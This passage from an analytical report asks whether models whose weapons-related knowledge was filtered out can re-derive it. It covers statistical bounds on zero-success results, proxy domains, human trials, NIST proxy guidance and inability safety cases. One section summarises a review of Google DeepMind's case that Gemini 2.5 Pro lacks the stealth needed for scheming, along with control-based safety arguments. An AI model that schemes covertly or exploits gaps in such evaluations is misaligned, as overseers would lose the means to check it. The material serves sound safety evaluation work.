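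Dividing 3 by the number of attempts approximates the bound and also gives 2.3%. A model with a 2.3% success rate would have a 90% chance of reaching the target at least once in another 100 attempts. The researchers would need about 3,000 attempts without a success to lower the bound to 0.1%.

Combining targets doesn't remove the problem. Without hints, Qwen3-4B-Thinking never recovered 10 of the 20 algorithms, failing 1,280 times in total. If all the attempts were independent, its average success rate on those ten would be below about 0.23%. But the rate could be 2.3% for one of the ten and zero for the other nine, and a single recoverable method may be enough to undermine a safety argument.

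The 128 attempts were also not 128 independent tests of whether a model can find the algorithm. They were spread over eight variants of one problem, or about 16 attempts per variant. Attempts on the same variant share its wording, and a phrase that happens to suggest the right idea helps all of them. Bay and Yearick compare repeated attempts on a problem to survey answers from members of one household, which tell a pollster less than the same number of answers from strangers. If $\rho$ is the correlation between attempts on the same variant, the standard correction from survey statistics gives

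$$\text{effective attempts} = \frac{128}{1 + 15\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 0.1$, the 128 attempts are equivalent to about 51 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to roughly 5.7%. This bound is approximate because the correction is exact for the uncertainty of an average but not for a run of zeros. In the extreme case, where all attempts on a variant succeed or fail together, the researchers have eight independent observations and the bound is 31%. The original 2.3% bound still holds for the average over the eight wordings they tried, but the larger figures apply to a new wording, which is what a future user would supply.

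When every attempt fails, the results contain no information about $\rho$, so researchers would have to estimate it from targets that the model sometimes reaches. It would be simpler to write more variants and make fewer attempts at each.

New wordings may also help the model explore, because another attempt from the same starting point often repeats an idea that has already failed. In *SWE-Trail* (2026), coding agents made five independent attempts to fix each software problem. On problems that none of the five solved, a single attempt covered 80% of the places in the code that the five tried to repair.

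### Tests that skip the removal

Some researchers skip removal and ask an intact model to rediscover published results. They can use the strongest available models without damaging them, and choose much harder targets than Euclid's algorithm. However, they need another way to rule out the possibility that the model is recalling the results from memory.

*FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) turns 30 recent papers on the behaviour of language models into tasks for AI agents. An agent receives a research question, the datasets and the evaluation criteria, but not the paper's experimental design or conclusion. It has to design an experiment, write and run the code, and state what it found. One task asks how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information appears in a long prompt. The published answer is that accuracy is highest when the information is near the beginning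 or end and lowest when it is in the middle.

An AI judge breaks the agent's conclusion and the published one into separate claims and compares them. The resulting F1 score combines the share of the agent's claims that are correct with the share of the published claims that the agent found. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 did best, at 46.7 out of 100, and Codex with GPT-5 scored 41.9. Most of these runs date from August 2025, so they are weak evidence about current agents, but they still show that running each task only once can be misleading. On one task, Claude Code averaged 66.7 over three runs with a standard deviation of 47.1, which is what two perfect runs and one complete failure would produce.

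To check whether memory helped the models, the researchers compared tasks from papers published before and after each model's training cutoff, grouped by difficulty. They found no consistent advantage for the older papers, but the groups were tiny. GPT-5 averaged 44.5 on seven medium tasks from before its cutoff and 23.1 on six from after it, which is what memory would predict. On the hard tasks, with five in each group, the average was higher for the later papers, 31.0 against 22.6. Only one easy task came after the cutoff. The researchers say the comparison suggests there is no strong effect but doesn't prove it.

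The researchers also argue that an agent that has seen the paper must still write working code and draw its conclusion from the output. This limits the value of memory, but an agent that remembers the finding still has a large advantage because it knows which experiment to run and which pattern to look for. The agents could also have searched the web for the paper. The researchers did not block this, though they found no sign of it in the logs.

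The workshop abstract *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, proposed a different way to limit memory by restating landmark discoveries as puzzles without their technical terms. It gives no results. The full paper, also called *AInstein* (2025), uses 1,214 papers from a 2025 machine learning conference instead of landmark discoveries. A language model rewrote each paper's abstract as a problem statement that leaves out the solution. A second model, without any documents or search, proposed a method and revised it in response to criticism. An AI judge then decided whether the proposal would solve the problem and whether it matched the published method.

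The best combination of models succeeded on 74% of the problems and matched the published method on 19%. In one match, two models given a problem about memory for hierarchical data both proposed the published idea of using hyperbolic space, which is curved and has enough room for branching structures. Using a different judge raised the success rate to 84%, and raised a weaker model's from 44% to 67%, but the rate of matches hardly changed. Nobody implemented the proposals, so "success" means only that the judge rated them convincing.

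Mishra and colleagues interpret many successes and few matches as a sign of real problem-solving rather than recall, but a model can also solve a problem by recalling a different method from the published one. In one of their examples, the published paper borrowed an unusual approach from neuroscience, while both models proposed well-known statistical methods. The models had finished training before the conference's submission deadline, but the researchers acknowledge that some papers may have been public before training ended. A separate comparison by 20 experts used papers submitted to the following year's conference, which makes recall of the paper itself much less likely. When the experts had a preference about which solution solved the problem better, they chose the model's over the published one 73.5% of the time, though agreement among them was modest.

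Both studies limit recall mainly through dates, which is looser than removing the knowledge and checking what remains. A paper's central idea may have circulated in talks, drafts or related work before its publication date. Neither study has an immediate-answer arm or control items to measure how much the model remembers. The researchers could easily add control items by asking each model what the authors called their method and setting aside the tasks where it answers correctly.

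### Signs of an unsound score

A reported score for re-derivation deserves suspicion if any of these apply:

- The study has no control items, or reasoning improves the control score about as much as the derivable one.
- The original model also fails the questions, or the model after removal fails them even with documents.
- The report gives coverage without the number of attempts, or the results come from a single run of an agent whose performance varies widely.
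- A score of zero has no upper bound, or the bound treats rewordings of one problem as independent tests.
- A search tool, code library or checker could have supplied the answer.
- Many of the failures are attempts that ran out of tokens.
- An AI judge decided what counts as correct, and nobody ran the solutions or tried a second judge.
- The only evidence against memory is a publication date.

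## Whether the result carries over to weapons knowledge

Suppose a study has none of these faults and finds that a model can re-derive the hour-line rule for sundials. The result carries over to the knowledge needed for a particular kind of weapon only if rebuilding that knowledge takes the same skill the study measured, and if it is about as easy to derive as the sundial rule from what the model still knows.

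Either condition can fail on its own. A model may be excellent at geometry but poor at predicting how a complicated mixture behaves, in which case the sundial study measured the wrong skill. Or it may have the right skill, but the missing knowledge may consist of measurements that nobody could work out by reasoning.

A model can perform very differently on scientific skills that look closely related. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on scientific advances from after each model's training cutoff. Given four possible approaches to a problem, GPT-5.4 picked the one that had led to the advance 79.2% of the time. When asked whether an advance would happen by a certain date, it was right 49.1% of the time. No model scored above 52.6% on the date questions, while always answering "no" would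 have scored 57%.

Forecasting is a different task from re-derivation, since the date of an advance depends on funding and luck as well as science. The models tested are also no longer among the best. Still, the result makes it risky to assume that a model with one scientific skill has related ones.

In a part of the study that comes closer to re-derivation, the researchers asked the models to design their own solutions, and an AI judge scored them. All six models scored low for resemblance to the published method, with GPT-5.4 the highest at 3.3 out of 10, while their feasibility scores ranged from 4.8 to 6.0. Someone who wanted to cause harm would not care whether a method matched the original, so a proxy study meant to inform a safety argument should count any solution that works, and report separately how often the model found the historical one.

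### Five differences between the domains

Suppose a developer takes the success rate in a proxy domain as an estimate of the chance that a filtered model could help someone produce a weapon. Five differences between the domains would bias that estimate:

| Feature | Typical proxy domain | Weapons domain | Estimate of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of knowledge that is derivable | Nearly all of it, for an algorithm | Often much less, because a lot comes from measurement and trial | Too high |
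| Hands-on skill | None | Often essential | Too high |
| Checking an attempt | Takes seconds and costs almost nothing | Often slow, expensive and dangerous | Too high |
| Related science left in the model | Depends on the boundary | Probably most of it | Too high or too low |
| Tools and literature | Withheld | Available to the user | Too low |

Pottery glaze, the glassy coating on fired clay, has more in common with a physical weapons domain than sundials do, and it is just as harmless. A model that had lost all its knowledge of glazes but kept its chemistry could work out that a glaze must melt before the pot softens, and that the glaze and the clay should shrink by similar amounts as they cool, or the glaze will crack or flake off. But the recipe that gives a smooth red surface in a particular kiln comes from test firings, so a model that could re-derive every one of 20 algorithms might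 still fail to produce it.

A low derivable share is less reassuring if ordinary reference books contain the empirical part. A filter aimed at glazes would not remove tables of melting points, and the model could combine those numbers with its own reasoning. The reassurance therefore depends on how much of the necessary empirical knowledge appears only in the removed text.

Hands-on skill affects whether a person can use the knowledge a model re-derives, not whether the model re-derives it. A beginner with a perfect glaze recipe can still apply the glaze too thickly or ruin it in the kiln.

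Quick checking helps in the proxy domain because it allows many attempts. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, at least one of the 128 attempts allowed in the algorithm experiment will almost certainly succeed. At the same success rate, a potter limited to five firings has only a $1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%$ chance of at least one success.

How much the remaining science helps a model depends on how much related material the researchers removed. The model that unlearned Dijkstra's algorithm kept Prim's, which is nearly the same method, so Dijkstra's was unusually easy to re-derive. If a weapons filter leaves nothing that similar, the proxy result overestimates the model's ability to recover the removed knowledge, and therefore the risk. But a proxy study that removes every supporting lemma underestimates the risk, because it leaves the model with less to work from than a real filter would.

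The last difference always makes the proxy estimate too low, because real users have search engines and libraries that are unavailable in a re-derivation test. Models' growing ability to do their own research was one of Jerry Wei's reasons for doubting filtering.

The sizes of these biases depend on who is using the model, so they do not simply cancel. For a novice working alone, the lack of hands-on skill may outweigh everything else, so the proxy result probably overestimates the risk. A trained professional with a laboratory already has the skill, can test some ideas, and knows which papers to give the model, so the same result could easily underestimate the risk from that user.

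Much of the table does not apply to cyberattacks. They need little physical skill, a program can often show within seconds whether an attempt worked, and a good deal of the knowledge follows from how computers work. The algorithm experiment is therefore a much closer match for cyber knowledge than for biological, chemical or nuclear knowledge.

### Physicists and the bomb

The closest equivalent to a removal experiment on real weapons knowledge used people. In 1964 a US weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked two young physicists with recent doctorates to design a nuclear weapon from unclassified sources alone, to find out whether a country with limited resources could do the same. A third physicist joined the following year. A 2025 briefing by the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified government documents, describes the project, known as the Nth Country Experiment.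 The work took about three years instead of the planned one, and the physicists' design was judged credible.

The organisers worried about contamination, as the designers of model experiments do. The physicists could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer through a facial expression. The project's report also has an appendix on what the physicists already knew about nuclear weapons and on possible leaks of secret information, both at the laboratory and in published work. In a model experiment, hints from the committee would correspond to a verifier that reveals too much, and prior knowledge and leaks would correspond to residual knowledge.

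The experiment shows that secrecy alone did not stop the physicists from working out the design. It is weaker evidence about what a filtered model could do from memory, because the physicists could consult a large published literature. They also knew that a bomb was possible, which the wartime designers had not known for certain. Filtering cannot remove that advantage, since anyone who asks a model for help with a weapon reveals that such a weapon exists or at least seems feasible.

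The physicists were also unusually able. James Frank, who edited the project's report, placed them in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates and doubted that just any three could have succeeded. The project ended with a design on paper, which nobody built.

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that building a weapon takes another kind of knowledge, called *tacit knowledge*. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definition of it as knowledge that people have not put into explicit form and perhaps cannot. Knowing how to ride a bicycle is the usual example. If weapons designers stopped work and trained no successors, this knowledge would be lost when they died, and nuclear weapons would be partly "uninvented". A later generation would have to reinvent them rather than simply copy the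 old ones.

The two sociologists summarised their case in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, published for the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima. Before the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos opened, the physicist Eugene Wigner advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them to work on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. The Soviet Union then set out to copy the American bomb using a spy's detailed description, but still took four years, slightly longer than the original project. This was partly because it had to produce the nuclear material and partly because its engineers had to develop the practical skills themselves.

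The Nth Country Experiment concerns a design on paper, and the uninvention argument mostly concerns turning a design into a weapon, so the two are compatible. There is some tension over design itself, because MacKenzie and Spinardi found that experienced designers relied heavily on judgement, while the Livermore physicists had no such experience. But MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly. Tacit knowledge probably matters more for an advanced and reliable weapon than for a basic one.

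The explicit knowledge is what a filtered model might re-derive. Text filtering removes only what people have written down, and the Nth Country result suggests that capable reasoners with a good library can rebuild a lot of that. A lack of tacit knowledge may well stop a user from succeeding, but it would do so whether or not the developer had filtered anything. A developer who relies on it is making a claim about the user's abilities rather than the model's, and needs separate evidence for that claim.

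### Laboratory trials with harmless materials

Some of that evidence comes from trials in which novices do laboratory work with AI assistance. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial so far. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete a set of tasks that stood in for a biological workflow that could be misused. Nobody taught them the techniques. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

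Only 5.2% of the group with AI (four people) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it (five people). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% and 18.8%. They calculated that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

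The AI group got further on average and did better on one routine laboratory skill (68.8% against 55.3%). Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI assistance therefore probably helped these novices a little, and a very large effect on them is unlikely.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a much bigger effect on computer-based work than the laboratory trial did, with access to AI raising novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The two studies had different participants and tasks, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the idea that models supply written knowledge more readily than manual skill. The computer tasks involved potentially hazardous knowledge, so they are closer to precursor proxies than to a proxy domain.

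The laboratory trial also shows how badly experts can misjudge transfer. Before it began, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group would finish the core sequence, about five times the actual figure. Their estimate for the internet group was also too high. Most arguments that a proxy resembles the real thing rely on this kind of expert judgement.

The models in both studies still had whatever relevant knowledge they had learned, so neither study tests re-derivation. The laboratory trial estimates a later step, how much a model's knowledge helps a person succeed. That estimate will need updating as models and their users improve. The barrier posed by tacit knowledge may also be weakening. Revill and Jefferson, in a paper on tacit knowledge and bioterrorism, argue that information technology has already eroded parts of it, and participants in both groups of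 the trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

A re-derivation study could include a similar step without any hazard. Researchers could filter knowledge of glazes out of a model's training data, ask the model to work out a glaze recipe, and have beginners use it to glaze and fire pots. A control group would get its recipe from an otherwise identical model trained without the filtering. If the control group also ruined its pots, the obstacle would be the beginners' lack of skill.

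Trials closer to real weapons work are unlikely to show whether the result carries over. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes comprehensive studies of AI's effect on weapons development as rare, expensive and limited by law and ethics. It concludes that existing evaluations could underestimate or overestimate the risk.

### Official guidance on proxies

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines also known as NIST AI 800-1, sorts test tasks by their relationship to the misuse they are meant to measure:

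- A *close match* is essentially the task a malicious user would carry out.
- A *safe proxy* is a less dangerous version that requires the same capabilities.
- A *subtask* is one step of the harmful task.
- A task that *requires similar capabilities* draws on skills that experts consider alike.
- A *simpler* task is one that experts are confident is much easier than the misuse.

Hong and colleagues' trial is roughly a safe proxy, or a set of subtasks. Re-deriving an algorithm or a sundial rule is not a safe proxy, because nobody has shown that it takes the same capabilities as rebuilding weapons knowledge. It fits better in the draft's "similar capabilities" category, where closer similarity makes the evidence stronger. If the tasks are only distantly related, the results would be used only where a large error is acceptable.

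Simpler tasks offer a way round this. If a model fails at a task much easier than the misuse, that is evidence of low risk even when the two tasks differ in important ways. The draft similarly recommends that teams trying to break through a model's safeguards use proxy tasks at least as easy as the real harm, and the same reasoning applies to re-derivation. A developer who wants to show that a model cannot rebuild weapons knowledge should test it on knowledge that is easier to rebuild.

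It is hard to know whether the proxy is easier to re-derive than weapons knowledge. According to the draft, performance on one task may be unreliable evidence about another, even when the two appear related. An algorithm is probably easier to re-derive than a body of knowledge full of measurements, but it may be harder than a weapons-related inference that takes only two steps from a standard textbook.

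### How much success and failure should change the estimate

The relative difficulty of the proxy determines whether a success or a failure is more informative. Let "can" mean that the filtered model is able to re-derive the weapons knowledge. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\frac{P(\text{can}\mid\text{result})}{P(\text{cannot}\mid\text{result})} = \frac{P(\text{can})}{P(\text{cannot})}\times\frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{can})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{cannot})}.$$

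When the harmless proxy subject is hard, success on it weakens the argument that a model can't re-derive weapons knowledge much more than failure supports that argument. Suppose a developer starts with a 20% probability that the model can re-derive the weapons knowledge, which is odds of 0.25. Suppose also that a model with this ability would succeed on the proxy 50% of the time, and a model without it 5% of the time. Success multiplies the odds by 50/5 = 10, which raises the probability to 71%. Failure multiplies them by 50/95, or about 0.53, which lowers the probability only to 12%.

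One objection is that proxy domains are easier than weapons domains, so success in one proves little. Suppose the success rates are instead 95% for a model that can re-derive the weapons knowledge and 50% for one that cannot. Success then raises the probability that the model can re-derive this knowledge only to 32%, and failure lowers it to about 2%. The objection is correct, but it reverses the asymmetry, making failure stronger evidence than success. A developer who dismisses a success because the proxy was easy must therefore accept that a failure on the same proxy would have been strong evidence of safety.

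Faults in the experiment weaken both kinds of evidence. The table adds a 20% chance that residual knowledge produces a success regardless of the model's ability, and a 25% chance that damage or learned avoidance produces a failure regardless:

| Proxy | Success if the model can | Success if it cannot | Probability after success | Probability after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 50% | 5% | 71% | 12% |
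| Hard, with possible residual knowledge | 60% | 24% | 38% | 12% |
| Easy | 95% | 50% | 32% | 2% |
| Easy, with possible damage | 71% | 38% | 32% | 10% |

Residual knowledge casts doubt on a result only when the model succeeds, so a team that hopes to challenge an inability argument should put most of its effort into the leakage checks. Damage from the removal casts doubt only on failures, so a team that hopes to support such an argument should focus on showing that the model still works, for example with the document arm and tests of general reasoning.

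Failures are probably harder to interpret than successes, since a success with clean control items has fewer alternative explanations. The published experiments also used small models, so their failures are even weaker evidence about leading models.

A success also weakens the inability argument in a way that depends less on these made-up numbers. Developers who make that argument often assume that a model cannot recover what they removed, without giving a reason specific to weapons. One clear re-derivation in any domain refutes that assumption. A developer can still argue that weapons knowledge is different, but then has to explain how, and the five features are the natural candidates.

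Supporting an inability argument also requires a very low final probability. To get from 20% to 1% with the hard proxy, a developer would need five failures in a row:

$$0.25 \times 0.526^5 \approx 0.01.$$

This calculation treats the five tests as independent. If they all used the same unlearning method and the same prompts, one flaw could have caused every failure, and the five together might provide little more evidence than one.

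The probabilities in this example are illustrative, and there are good reasons not to use such numbers in a real assessment. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) considered whether each piece of evidence would be more likely if a safety claim were true than if it were false. It reported the answers in words rather than numbers because the likelihoods would have been highly subjective, the evidence overlapped, and the main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right thing.

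### Inability arguments in safety cases

The argument they reviewed was a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. AI developers borrowed the idea from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In Clymer and colleagues' standard structure for an inability argument, testers first identify how someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe. They then design *proxy tasks*, chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out those plans. The developer must show that the model fails even after fine-tuning on the tasks, that fine-tuning reliably brings out what a model can do, and that the model will stay incapable while it is in use.

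The fine-tuning step is a problem for an argument from missing knowledge, because fine-tuning that includes the removed material restores the knowledge, often with few resources. If attackers could obtain similar material, a filtered model with public weights would fail to meet the standard, even if it were poor at re-derivation. The argument is more plausible for a model that stays on the developer's servers, where the developer controls fine-tuning. But Clymer and colleagues' definition covers any setting the model could realistically end up in, which might include one where its weights have been stolen.

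*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out an inability argument for cyberattacks in more detail. One step replaces a claim about the model's real capability with a claim about its performance on proxy tasks. This step needs a supporting claim, backed by experiments or expert opinion, that the tasks and the pass mark are adequate. The template also lists *defeaters*, or reasons the argument might fail. One is that evaluators under commercial pressure could choose tasks that the model happens to do badly on.

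This defeater is especially concerning for re-derivation because developers have so much freedom in choosing the proxy. In the algorithm experiment, for example, a developer could report only the half of the algorithms that Qwen3-4B-Thinking never recovered without hints, and claim that the model failed every time. Goemans and colleagues suggest outside validation of the choice. Publishing the list of targets before testing would also help.

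A re-derivation study supports what *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) calls an *indirect* inability argument. A direct argument relies on tests of the dangerous action itself, while an indirect one shows that the model lacks a skill the action is supposed to require, in this case the ability to rebuild missing knowledge. The weak point is the assumption that the action requires this skill, since a user who can give the model the right documents does not need it to re-derive anything.

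Barrett and colleagues found a similar weakness in Google DeepMind's case about scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the stealth and situational awareness needed to cause severe harm this way. The reviewers replied that severe harm does not always require exceptional stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers without anyone hiding anything. They judged that the proxy tests moderately supported the narrow claim that the model did poorly on those tasks, but only weakly supported the broader claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in actual use.

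That distinction applies to re-derivation. A study with good controls and many failed attempts could strongly support the claim that a model cannot re-derive KMP. But it would only weakly support the claim that the model cannot re-derive weapons knowledge until someone had tested whether results carry over from one domain to another.

Barrett and colleagues also recommend that a safety case state how long it remains valid. They note that developers are trying to build some of the abilities that the case assumes are absent. This is especially true of re-derivation, since better scientific reasoning is one of the main things developers want from new models. One model's failure to re-derive the knowledge is little evidence that its successor would also fail, so the developer would have to repeat the test with each release.

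Other work gives inability a shrinking role in safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expected early cases to rely on it, but also expected systems to cross the dangerous thresholds eventually if progress continued. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reworks Google DeepMind's case so that it depends mainly on control measures, which limit the harm a capable model can do. Many of the remaining defeaters would be fatal to a case based on inability alone, and the paper finds a strong argument for dropping the inability branch. One of those defeaters is that two supposedly separate claims rest on the same method of proxy testing, so a single flaw in the method could undermine both, as with the five failures that share a flaw.

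A safety case that relies on several safeguards depends less on a re-derivation study. If models are good at rebuilding what a filter removed, the developer should give filtering little weight and rely more on classifiers and monitoring. If they are poor at it, filtering adds some protection, but the case still holds if the proxy turns out to be misleading.

### Testing transfer across domains

Researchers can't publicly check a proxy result against weapons knowledge, but they can measure how well results in some harmless domains predict results in others. Goemans and colleagues mention a related idea, *prediction evals*, which test how accurately someone can forecast a model's results under conditions nobody has tried yet.

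The simplest version predicts how a new model will do in a familiar domain. Suppose each model has an ability $a$ and each domain a difficulty $b$, and the success rate $p$ follows

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a - b.$$

Model A re-derives 50% of the sundial targets and 20% of the medical ones. On this scale the two scores are 0 and −1.39, so medicine is 1.39 harder. Model B re-derives 73% of the sundial targets, which is a score of 0.99. Its predicted score in medicine is 0.99 − 1.39 = −0.40, which corresponds to about 40% of the targets. If B gets about 40%, the sundial result has carried over. If it gets 5%, the two domains probably require different skills, and a single number is not enough to describe a model's ability.

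The difficulty of weapons knowledge is harder to estimate because researchers have no published success rates for it. They would have to predict it from features such as the five in the table. To test this method, they could score every proxy domain on each feature, fit the formula to all but one domain, and predict the success rates in the one left out. They would then repeat this for every domain.

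The study would need many domains. A formula with five feature weights and a constant can fit almost any six domains perfectly, so a good fit to six would not be evidence that the formula works. Twenty algorithms would not serve as twenty separate domains, since they are alike on nearly every feature. The set should include subjects that are mostly empirical, slow to check or dependent on manual skill, such as pottery glazes, alongside algorithms and invented worlds. Otherwise the weapons domain would lie far outside the range in which anyone had tested the formula.

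The team should also test models of different sizes from several developers and use more than one removal method. If every model went through the same unlearning procedure, their results might agree because the procedure damaged them all in the same way. The team should then compare the predictions with a simple baseline, such as each model's score on an ordinary mathematics exam. If that score predicts re-derivation just as well, the proxy studies add little for the work they take.

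The size of the formula's past prediction errors would show how far a proxy result can be trusted. Suppose the formula predicts a 5% success rate for a new domain, and its past predictions had a standard error of 1.5 on the log-odds scale. A range of two standard errors either side would run from 0.3% to 51%, which is too wide to be useful in a safety case. With a standard error of 0.5, the range would be 2% to 13%. That would be informative, but still too high for a developer who needs to rule out even occasional success.

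Good predictions across harmless subjects would not guarantee a good prediction for weapons knowledge, which may have some feature that no harmless subject shares. A government laboratory could run one secret test, as Livermore did with its physicists. Researchers would publish their prediction first. Staff with the right clearances would then run the test and announce only whether the result fell within the predicted range.
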